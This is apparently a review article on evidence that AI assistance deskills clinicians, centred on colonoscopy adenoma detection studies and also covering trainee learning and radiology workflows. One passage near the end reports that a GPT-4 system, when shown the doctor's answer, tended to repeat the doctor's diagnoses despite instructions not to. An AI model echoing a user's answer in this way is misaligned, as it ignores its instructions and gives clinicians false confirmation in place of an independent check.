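The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI was introduced, allowing for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms and for differences between doctors (adjusted odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

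The ACCEPT trial randomised the use of AI, but the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% comes from comparing one three-month period with the next. Some reviews wrongly describe the study that reported this fall as a randomised trial.

A comment quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected at most a small effect, and that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

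### Whether the AI caused it

The doctors' results with the AI on don't fit the deskilling explanation well. Their ADR on those examinations was 25.3% (186 of 734), which is also below 28.4%. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI should have produced a clear gain. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised the ADR by about a fifth. If these doctors had kept their skills and seen similar patients, a gain of that size would have raised their ADR to about 34%.

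Deskilling can explain the 25.3% only if the doctors also searched less carefully with the AI on and the software didn't make up for it. That is possible, because the software can mark only what the camera shows. But a change that affected every examination that winter, such as a group of patients with fewer adenomas, would explain both results more simply. If the doctors would have found adenomas in 22.4% of those patients without AI even with no loss of skill, a relative gain of a fifth with AI would have raised the rate to about 27%, close to the 25.3% observed.

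The same figure shows that doctors in this study didn't find adenomas in a larger share of patients with the AI than they had before it arrived. This counters a common reason for not worrying about deskilling, which one expert quoted by the UK's Science Media Centre summed up as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

The mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Among the unaided examinations, more in the second period were on men and more used sedation. Budzyń and colleagues point out that both would normally raise the ADR. But the patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower it.

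Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the result, so if differences between patients explain the fall, they must be ones the adjustment missed. The reason for the examination is an obvious candidate. It was unknown for 35% of patients before the AI was introduced and 40% afterwards, and the adjustment only separated patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, from everyone else.

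Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested to Science Media Centre España that the sharp rise in workload could have tired the doctors. This is hard to judge because the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. The doctors may have done the extra ones in time they used to spend on screening, in which case their total workload rose much less.

The study didn't follow doctors at similar centres without AI, a comparison that would have settled much of this argument. If their adenoma detection rate had also fallen that winter, the AI would have been an unlikely cause.

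The fall also varied widely between centres. The paper's counts give these rates:

| Centre | ADR before AI | ADR after, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

ADR fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the other two had less to lose, but they also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The same could apply to the five female doctors, whose ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Regression to the mean can explain why some groups fell more than others, but not the overall fall, unless the four centres together happened to have an unusually good autumn.

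The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not fall. This is weak evidence that the doctors were missing only less dangerous growths, because they found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) adds that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the scope out, which would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying. She also notes that their ADR was low by American standards (the target is now 35%), so the result may not apply to doctors with higher ADRs.

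### Lost skill or less attention

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably had not forgotten how to find adenomas. According to Germenis, Heudel and colleagues attribute deskilling in their review to less practice, handing mental work to the machine, and supervising the task instead of doing it. The Polish doctors still had plenty of practice, since they did 47% of their examinations without AI.

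Budzyń and colleagues also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much within a few months. They use this to rule out ordinary drift in skill, but it counts equally against a rapid loss of ability caused by AI.

A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when detection software was on. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected support from software.

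In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov interpret the eye-movement result to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. But the eye movements were recorded with the AI on, so they are evidence of how doctors behave while using it. To connect this result to the Polish one, someone would have to track the same doctors' eyes before they had used the software and again after switching it off.

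van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter under the original paper's title, propose a less gloomy explanation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel and judging what they find. In this view, the change becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills its doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The letter recommends auditing performance with and without AI as two separate measures.

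This is a sensible way to think about deskilling in general, but the Polish figures give it little support. If the doctors had moved their effort to something more useful, they should have done better with the AI on than they did before it was introduced.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more cautious than many headlines had been. They called the study hypothesis-generating and said the field needed trials to find out whether the effect was real. They also agreed that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to detect and were not counted in the study's adenoma detection rate.

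The Polish researchers also raise the possibility that most of the evidence for AI in colonoscopy exaggerates its benefit. Randomised trials usually compare examinations with and without AI, and the difference would look too large if the doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without it. Zhou objects that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had been using AI.

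### Three years in Yokohama

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI detection software, and the hospital divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with AI to 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms. In a conference abstract of the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) report an adenoma detection rate of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

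To find out whether unaided skill was changing, the researchers used a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results differ from a target. In a simple version, suppose the target ADR is 25%. After each examination:

new total = old total + 0.25 − result

The result is 1 if the doctor finds an adenoma and 0 otherwise. Each examination that finds no adenoma therefore adds 0.25 to the total, and each one that finds an adenoma subtracts 0.75. The total stays level if the doctor finds adenomas in 25% of patients. Every 50 examinations, it falls by 2.5 if she finds them in 30% and rises by 2.5 if she finds them in 20%.

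A single block of 50 examinations proves little, because chance alone often changes the total by three or more. Over hundreds, a steady difference becomes visible. Boundary lines on the chart mark acceptable and unacceptable performance. Teachers use similar charts to decide when a trainee is competent. In *Applying a statistical method in transvaginal ultrasound training*, the line crossed the limit after 20 to 44 scans, depending on what the trainee was looking for.

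Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors by their ADR before the software arrived into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients, and low detectors, who had found them in fewer. On examinations without AI, the high detectors' line fell below the chart's lower boundary, which indicates acceptable performance, and the researchers concluded that these doctors were learning faster. The low detectors' line stayed between the two boundaries, so the chart had not shown their performance to be either acceptable or unacceptable, though the researchers describe this result as no significant change.

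A cumulative sum can also miss a decline in skill, because it compares doctors with a fixed target instead of with their own past performance. In the simple version above, a doctor whose ADR drops from 40% to 30% still beats the 25% target. Her line keeps going down, but less steeply, and anyone who checks only whether it has crossed a boundary will conclude that she is doing well.

The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). That works out to an average of 44 matched unaided examinations per doctor over three years, fewer than one block of 50. The result therefore describes high and low detectors as groups and provides little evidence about any individual doctor. The doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden a modest loss of skill caused by AI.

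An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of the software doesn't deskill doctors. "Robust" is generous for an observational study at one hospital, and the editorial notes that the team included developers of the software. It also says the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although every doctor in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

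### The dispute over missed cancers

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, the British readers Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors in the Japanese data had found more large adenomas, high-grade adenomas and cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths while they overlooked dangerous ones. If so, a higher ADR with AI would no longer indicate better protection against cancer.

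In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported figures of 3.0% with AI and 4.6% without for high-grade adenomas, and 0.7% and 1.8% for cancers. These look like percentages of all the growths found. They can't be percentages of patients, because 31 cancers among 2,356 patients is 1.3%. Since AI finds many extra small growths, the dangerous ones become a smaller share of the total even if doctors find just as many.

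| | With AI (2,356 patients) | Without AI (2,356 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 | 79 |
| Invasive cancers | 16 | 31 |

Counted this way, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears. The difference in cancers is less striking than in the published percentages, but still large enough to need an explanation.

The Japanese team argued that the two groups of patients probably still differed after matching. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the software was unlikely to make much difference to whether doctors found them. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the study's other comparisons between rooms less reliable. If the matching failed to balance cancer between the groups, it may also have failed to balance the patients' chances of having an adenoma.

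### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest counterpart to the Polish study. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp was an adenoma.

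| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is compatible with a moderate loss or a small gain, but not with a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The less experienced doctors also showed no significant change, with an odds ratio of 1.03. Their overall rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% largely because three doctors with below-average rates did very few examinations in the last phase.

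Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who are used to having AI might be less attentive when it is unavailable, but recover once it is gone for good. If so, a hospital whose software fails for an afternoon faces a greater risk than one that withdraws it permanently.

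The experienced Norwegians may also have kept their skills because they paid too little attention to the AI to become dependent on it. The AI didn't increase their detection even while it was on, and the researchers wonder whether some of them disliked it too much to use it effectively.

The trial had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so improvement over time could have hidden a loss of skill, as in Japan. The doctors also estimated polyp size by eye, using an instrument for comparison. But the reason for an examination can matter a lot, because patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer had about two and a half times the odds of a polyp of this size, compared with patients with symptoms. The Polish adjustment grouped surveillance patients with those examined for other or unknown reasons.

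### Better results with the AI on

By far the largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), covers about 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. The health system randomly chose 42 facilities to receive detection devices between October 2022 and February 2023, and another 97 served as controls.

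| | ADR before | ADR after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities with AI | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 |
| Control facilities | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 |

This is good evidence that making AI available increased adenoma detection. It also weakens the suggestion that trials show a benefit only because their control groups have lost skill, because the study compared facilities that had the devices with the same facilities before they got them and with facilities that did not have them during the study.

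The study doesn't measure how well the doctors perform without AI. The facilities recorded an ADR of about 55% with the devices. Unaided ADR could have stayed at 50.7% while the devices added about four points, or it could have fallen to 46% while they added nine. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial with a similar warning, that the devices might act as a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of skill until someone removes the devices.

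Detection of other lesions did not change significantly, and the study didn't follow patients long enough to count later cancers. Dominitz and colleagues write that the effect on doctors' skills "remains undetermined".

### What a sound test needs

| Study | Same doctors tested unaided before and after? | Doctors without AI followed over the same period? | Unaided examinations after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
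| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | No | 648 |
| Okumura and colleagues | Earlier ADR used only to group them | No | 2,356 |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | No | 1,521 |
| Dominitz and colleagues | No, AI available afterwards | Yes | None reported separately |

The Veterans study had the controls that the other three lacked, but it didn't report how its doctors performed without the devices. A health system of this size could measure that fairly easily by switching the devices off for a few weeks at randomly chosen facilities and comparing their ADR with that of the control facilities during the same weeks. The comparison would need to account for the difference between the two groups before the devices arrived.

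A smaller network could randomise doctors to work with or without AI for six months, then have both groups work without it at the same time. If those who had used AI found fewer adenomas, changes in season, patients or workload would be unlikely to explain the difference. Repeating the comparison a month later would help distinguish a brief lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill. The researchers should also record withdrawal time and the reason for every examination.

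The doctors would know that the AI was off and might try harder than usual, at least for the first few days, which is a reason to make the unaided period last several weeks. Withholding AI from patients for that long is defensible, since nobody has shown that AI prevents cancer. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline makes no recommendation on using AI because of very low certainty about long-term outcomes.

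Such a trial needs a lot of examinations. For an 80% chance of detecting a change between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a standard formula gives:

examinations per period = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036, or about 822 examinations per period (825 with a slightly more exact version). The Polish study had 795 and 648, and the researchers had not calculated a sample size in advance. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about twice as many.

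Even 825 is too low for most real studies:

- **Clustering.** A doctor can have a good or bad few months, so her results are not independent of one another. If each doctor does 42 examinations per period and their results have a correlation of just 0.01 within it, the number rises by 41%, to about 1,160.
- **Controls.** Researchers who compare the change in one group with the change in another have two uncertain changes to estimate. Before any allowance for clustering, they need about 1,650 examinations per group in each period, or 6,600 in total.
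- **Smaller losses.** Detecting a fall of two points, from 28.4% to 26.4%, would take about 7,800 examinations per period, even without controls or clustering.

A single doctor's short record therefore can't show whether she has lost skill. If her true ADR stays at 28.4%, she could find adenomas in 44 to 69 of 200 patients by chance alone, an ADR of 22% to 35%. One experienced doctor in the Norwegian trial went from 36.1% to 28.5%, a bigger fall than the Polish average, and another went from 14.3% to 27.7%. The first change could easily be chance, and the second is based on only 47 examinations in the last phase. These figures alone give little reason to retrain the first doctor or praise the second.

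### Mammograms, slides, contours and treatment choices

Sánchez reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. The review therefore has no equivalent result for mammography, pathology, contouring or treatment choice, but this doesn't show that skills in those fields are safe.

The over-reliance studies described earlier don't show whether skills decline, even when they include readings without AI, because none tested the same clinicians unaided before and after months of regular AI use.

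Contouring deserves attention soon because AI replaces practice more completely there than in any other task. The Polish doctors still did about half of their colonoscopies unaided, but an oncologist whose department uses AI-drafted contours for every patient may not outline a heart by hand for years. The usual explanation of deskilling, that people forget what they stop doing, fits the oncologist much better than the Polish doctors. Most UK cancer centres already use AI in radiotherapy planning, so many have missed the chance to test their staff before introducing it.

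A department may be able to recover a baseline from its archives. An oncologist can redraw organs by hand on scans that she contoured before the department had the software, without seeing her old outlines. A panel then outlines the same organs, and the department compares how closely her old and new outlines match the panel's. Radiologists could similarly reread old mammograms, and pathologists old slides, if the original records show what each person concluded alone. Everyone would judge the same cases twice, so differences between patients couldn't explain a change in performance, as they could in the colonoscopy studies. Some would work more carefully in a test than they did in routine work, so the comparison could miss a small decline.

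Treatment choice is the hardest to test in this way. A tumour board could reconsider its old cases without AI, but guidelines and drugs have changed since then, so a different answer may be a better one. Independent specialists could judge each decision against the guidelines in force when it was made, but this would still measure expert opinion.

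## Trainees who learn with AI from the start

When the software fails, an experienced endoscopist still has whatever skill she built before it arrived, but a trainee who has always worked with it may never have built that skill. The trainee's records also won't contain an earlier, better score that would reveal the problem.

A trainee's results with AI may look reassuring. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, senior residents found 55.4% of cancers without AI and 64.1% with it, while consultants found 68.5% without AI. Nothing suggests that AI had held these residents back, but a department that saw only their results with AI would place them about four percentage points behind an unaided consultant, when the gap in unaided performance was 13 points.

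Weaknesses from training may also persist. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, cite research in which trainees' adenoma detection rates predicted their later performance and improved little after training ended. Experienced clinicians face risks too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience can still know little about a particular condition, so an oncologist who takes on an unfamiliar cancer is partly in the position of a trainee.

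### What practice teaches, and what the software takes over

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied a Polish centre where trainees take a theory course, watch colonoscopies for a month and practise without patients. They then do at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision. In each one, the trainee has to search the bowel wall and decide whether a slight bump deserves a second look. Her supervisor can point out a polyp she has missed, and the laboratory report shows whether the growths she removed were adenomas. Computer-aided detection (CADe) takes over much of the work of spotting polyps, but she still has to steer the scope, expose the hidden folds and judge what she finds.

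A trainee who contours by hand has to decide where the heart ends on every slice, and a consultant's corrections show her where she tends to go wrong. When she starts from an AI draft, she checks those decisions instead of making them. Checking is a hard task for a beginner, since even the qualified physicians in the Essen bladder study left about 70% of the draft's error in place.

A trainee learns to choose treatments by reading the records, proposing a plan and hearing the tumour board's objections. An LLM can summarise the records and propose the plan, so she may arrive at the meeting without having weighed the options herself. The discussion matters more here than in the other tasks because the patient's outcome may take years to appear and is a poor guide to whether the plan was right.

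### Trainees' results while the AI is on

Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials of CADe, four of them in doctors who were still in formal training.

| Trial | Trainees | ADR without CADe | Relative change with CADe (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8, with no independent colonoscopies | 16.2% | +28% (−13% to +89%) |
| Japan | 6, with 0 to 20 colonoscopies | 61.0% | −4% (−23% to +18%) |
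| Hong Kong | 22, with fewer than 500 | 44.5% | +29% (+12% to +49%) |
| United States | 16, with a median of 84 in the first year of the fellowship and 468 in the third | 34.9% | +16% (−1% to +36%) |

Together, the four trials suggest that trainees with CADe find adenomas in about six more patients per 100. The Japanese trial, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, which looks like an exception, mainly measured the share of adenomas that trainees missed. An expert who didn't know what the trainee had found examined every patient again. Trainees with CADe had missed 25.6% of adenomas, compared with 38.6% for those without it.

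The trials show that patients do better, at least on detection, when a trainee uses CADe. None of them tested the trainees afterwards without the software, so they can't show whether the trainees learned anything from using it, as Altal and colleagues state explicitly.

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, to score COVID-19 lung damage on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. The residents scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with the AI's scores always shown. When they had the choice, they asked for AI in 70% of cases. Their errors fell significantly with AI, and their agreement with one another rose from 0.67 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

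Savardi and colleagues call these gains "upskilling", but they measured them with the AI available and never tested the residents without it afterwards. When the AI's score was off by more than three points, the residents' scores were off by an average of 2.8 to 2.9 points. The researchers call this resilience because the residents' errors had stopped growing in step with the AI's, but five expert radiologists had agreed that an error of more than two points was unacceptable. Some of those X-rays may have been difficult to score, and no resident scored the same ones without AI for comparison.

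### Trainees' results after the AI is gone

Two colonoscopy studies measured unaided performance afterwards. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors did not keep the improvement they had shown with CADe, contrary to what Pedersen and colleagues expected, although the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.79 to 1.34) is compatible with a modest gain or loss.

An average of about 17 months passed between those two phases. Early-career doctors might normally improve over that time, so the flat result could mean that CADe slowed their learning. But they may already have reached a plateau. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADR stopped changing after their first 300 colonoscopies, and the doctors in this trial had done between 100 and 1,000 before it began. Because the trial had no comparison group, neither explanation can be ruled out. The trial is also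 a poor test of never-skilling, because all the doctors had learned the basics before the study introduced CADe.

The Polish study by Orzeszko and colleagues comes closer, and its result favours AI. It compared three doctors who had trained with CADe with three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did unaided after training.

| First 3,000 unaided colonoscopies in each group | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
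|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found (ADR) | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| At least one sessile (flat, easily missed) lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Median withdrawal time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

This is the opposite of what one would expect if AI caused never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned from the software's alerts to inspect the bowel thoroughly, and that even the false alarms helped because the trainees had to check them.

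The reported 95% confidence interval for the ADR difference is 2.9 to 7.6 points, but it doesn't account for clustering, even though only six doctors did the 6,000 examinations. If results from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.01, each doctor's 1,000 examinations carry about as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.01), or 91 independent ones. The interval then runs from about −3 to 13 points. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training, their mentors varied, and the researchers had no record of their ADR during training. The three who trained with CADe may just have been better endoscopists. The study gives good reason to doubt that CADe always prevents learning, but only weak support for buying it to train doctors.

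### The case for AI as a teacher

Software can respond immediately to every scan a trainee reads, even though a consultant can't sit beside her for all of them. It can also take her through hundreds of stored cases with known answers, including cancers she might see only once a year in the clinic.

Some small experiments support this. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, those taught face to face by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that medical students who trained with AI got better at finding hip fractures, but that AI made no significant difference to students learning to read chest X-rays. The hip fracture group practised on 100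 cases and the chest X-ray group on only 15. The chest software also had the harder task of recognising several conditions, and was less accurate.

In the clinic, however, the AI often gives its answer before the trainee has tried to find one. A CADe box that appears as soon as a polyp comes into view prompts the trainee, whereas one that appeared after she had passed the polyp or decided to stop would give her feedback. The software also can't correct her when it misses the same thing she does. The Polish result suggests that prompts may still build good habits, but none of these studies compared trainees who saw the AI's answer before trying themselves with trainees who saw it afterward.

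### What software engineers learned with and without AI

An experiment outside medicine shows more clearly how AI can interfere with learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomised 52 people, most of them software developers, to work with or without an AI assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. They all then took a quiz on the library without AI.

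The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company both researchers were working with. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so this result goes against its commercial interest. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster. The biggest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

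How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
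| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have both asked better questions and scored higher. Only the 17-point difference between the randomised groups is good evidence of cause and effect.

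That difference matters for medicine because the AI group did worst at finding errors, which is the skill a doctor needs to supervise AI. But the quiz came right after one short session, so it is weak evidence about the effects of several years of residency. Learning to see a flat polyp may also differ from learning how a software library works. Faulty code often fails within seconds, but a missed polyp gives no such signal, so a trainee endoscopist who works alone can repeat a mistake for months unless a supervisor, a laboratory report or perhaps an AI system reveals it. Removing the AI would therefore help her less than it helped the engineers.

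### Learning the software's mistakes

Direct evidence of mis-skilling is even scarcer. None of these studies checked whether trainees repeat an AI system's characteristic errors when they work alone. In the Hong Kong trial, trainees removed growths that turned out not to be precancerous more often with CADe (52.1%, against 35.0% without it). They could be learning to mistake the software's false alarms for adenomas, or they could just be following its on-screen markings while it is running.

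*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "mis-skilling" for cases where clinicians abandon a correct judgment after wrong AI advice, but these are only over-reliance unless the clinicians keep making the error without the AI. A department could test for mis-skilling by picking an error that its software makes consistently, such as ending the heart outline too low, and asking trainees to draw that region by hand. If those who learned with the software also end the outline too low, while those who learned without it err in both directions, mis-skilling is the likely explanation.

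### A training sequence that a department can check

Suppose a trainee is learning to contour the heart. She draws it by hand, and the system saves her outline before showing her the AI's. She then marks every place where the two differ by more than, say, 5 mm. A consultant goes through those places with her and decides which line is right, or whether both are wrong. Every three months she outlines ten new hearts with the AI off, and the department compares her outlines with a specialist panel's. The AI's outlines should never be the answer key, because she would then score best by copying the software's mistakes.

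| Step | What the department can check | Evidence that it helps trainees learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided attempt | Whether she saved an answer before the AI's appeared | Expert opinion |
| Comparison with the AI | How often they differed, and who was right | A few small studies, with mixed results |
| Explanation of disagreements | Whether she can give the reason for each correction | One small trial of a similar method |
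| Periodic AI-off assessment | Her score on new cases against specialists' answers | A sound way to measure skill, but its timing and its effect on learning rest on opinion |

*ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, the trial in the third row, randomised 45 first-year residents in China to study with textbooks and medical websites, with ChatGPT alone, or with ChatGPT and a weekly hour in which a senior doctor corrected ChatGPT's answers. The last group did best. The hour with the doctor replaced an hour of private study, so the group's advantage didn't come from studying longer.

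Experts disagree about when trainees should first use AI. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (January 2026) suggests restricting access until they have basic competence. Altal and colleagues prefer a staged approach in which trainees commit to their own assessment before seeing the AI's. For contours and stored images, either approach poses little risk to the patient because a consultant approves the result anyway. In colonoscopy, working without computer-aided detection (CADe) could mean a missed adenoma, so a supervisor needs to watch the screen closely during early unaided practice.

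The assessments can be short. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, each student read 20 X-rays without AI the day after a one-hour lesson. A department that wants to know what its trainees retain should wait longer than a day. It should also plot each trainee's scores with and without AI on the same chart. A trainee whose scores rise with AI but stay flat without it over several assessments needs more unaided cases, even if their daily work looks good.

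## Choosing a workflow and safeguards

A cancer service faces trade-offs when it decides who reads first, which cases need a doctor, what the screen shows and what to monitor. For example, a trainee can record her own answer before she sees the AI's because her department expects her to work slowly. The same safeguard may slow down a consultant with a full list and lead her to reject good advice.

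### Who reads first

The AI's answer can appear when the doctor opens the case or after she has recorded an opinion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared these two workflows in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings.

The radiologists who recorded an opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. Recording an opinion first therefore reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its answers from the start gained only slightly from agreeing with it more, because they also accepted more of its errors.

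Recording an opinion first did not make the task longer, which surprised the researchers. But when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion, even though disagreement is a good reason to ask for one.

In the Milan mammography study described earlier, radiologists followed altered advice about a third of the time, and it made almost no difference whether they recorded their own judgement before or after seeing it. Asking doctors to commit first is a weak safeguard if they then change their answer to match the advice.

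*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, provides the best evidence for written cases. They gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own reasoning with the doctor's. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group (1.1 to 16).

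The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show which order protects better against wrong advice. But the doctors who went first recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, so their scores could be compared before and after. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. A service that always shows the AI's answer first can't calculate these figures from its ordinary records.

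When the doctors went first, they pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions not to. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% when the AI had. A tumour board that wants an independent opinion from an LLM should therefore record its plan somewhere the model can't access. Newer models may be less prone to this, and a department can check by submitting the same case with and without a wrong plan attached.

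### An alert only when the doctor and the AI disagree

In a workflow used in German breast screening, the doctor judges each mammogram first and doesn't have to review the AI's opinion on every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

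| Among 260,739 women screened with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found in those women | 204 |

Radiologists saw fewer than nine alerts per 1,000 women, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. By contrast, the software in the 2003 experiment marked most of the mammograms from healthy women. Mammograms with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified, but alerts were rare enough that they added little reading time overall.

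Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination instead of having it assigned at random, so adjusting for the known differences may not have removed all of the bias. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

The system was also only partly doctor-first, because it tagged 59% of the mammograms in the AI group as "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds and found 13 cancers per 100,000, compared with 23 per 100,000 tagged mammograms in the control group, where nobody could see the tags. The tag may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers, much as a missing mark does, but the rate may also have been lower because they used the AI for easier mammograms.

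It is unclear whether radiologists reading lung scans should use AI during their own reading or after it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on lung nodules, reports higher sensitivity with both workflows but could not compare them statistically. Reading time rose when radiologists used the AI afterward, though not significantly.

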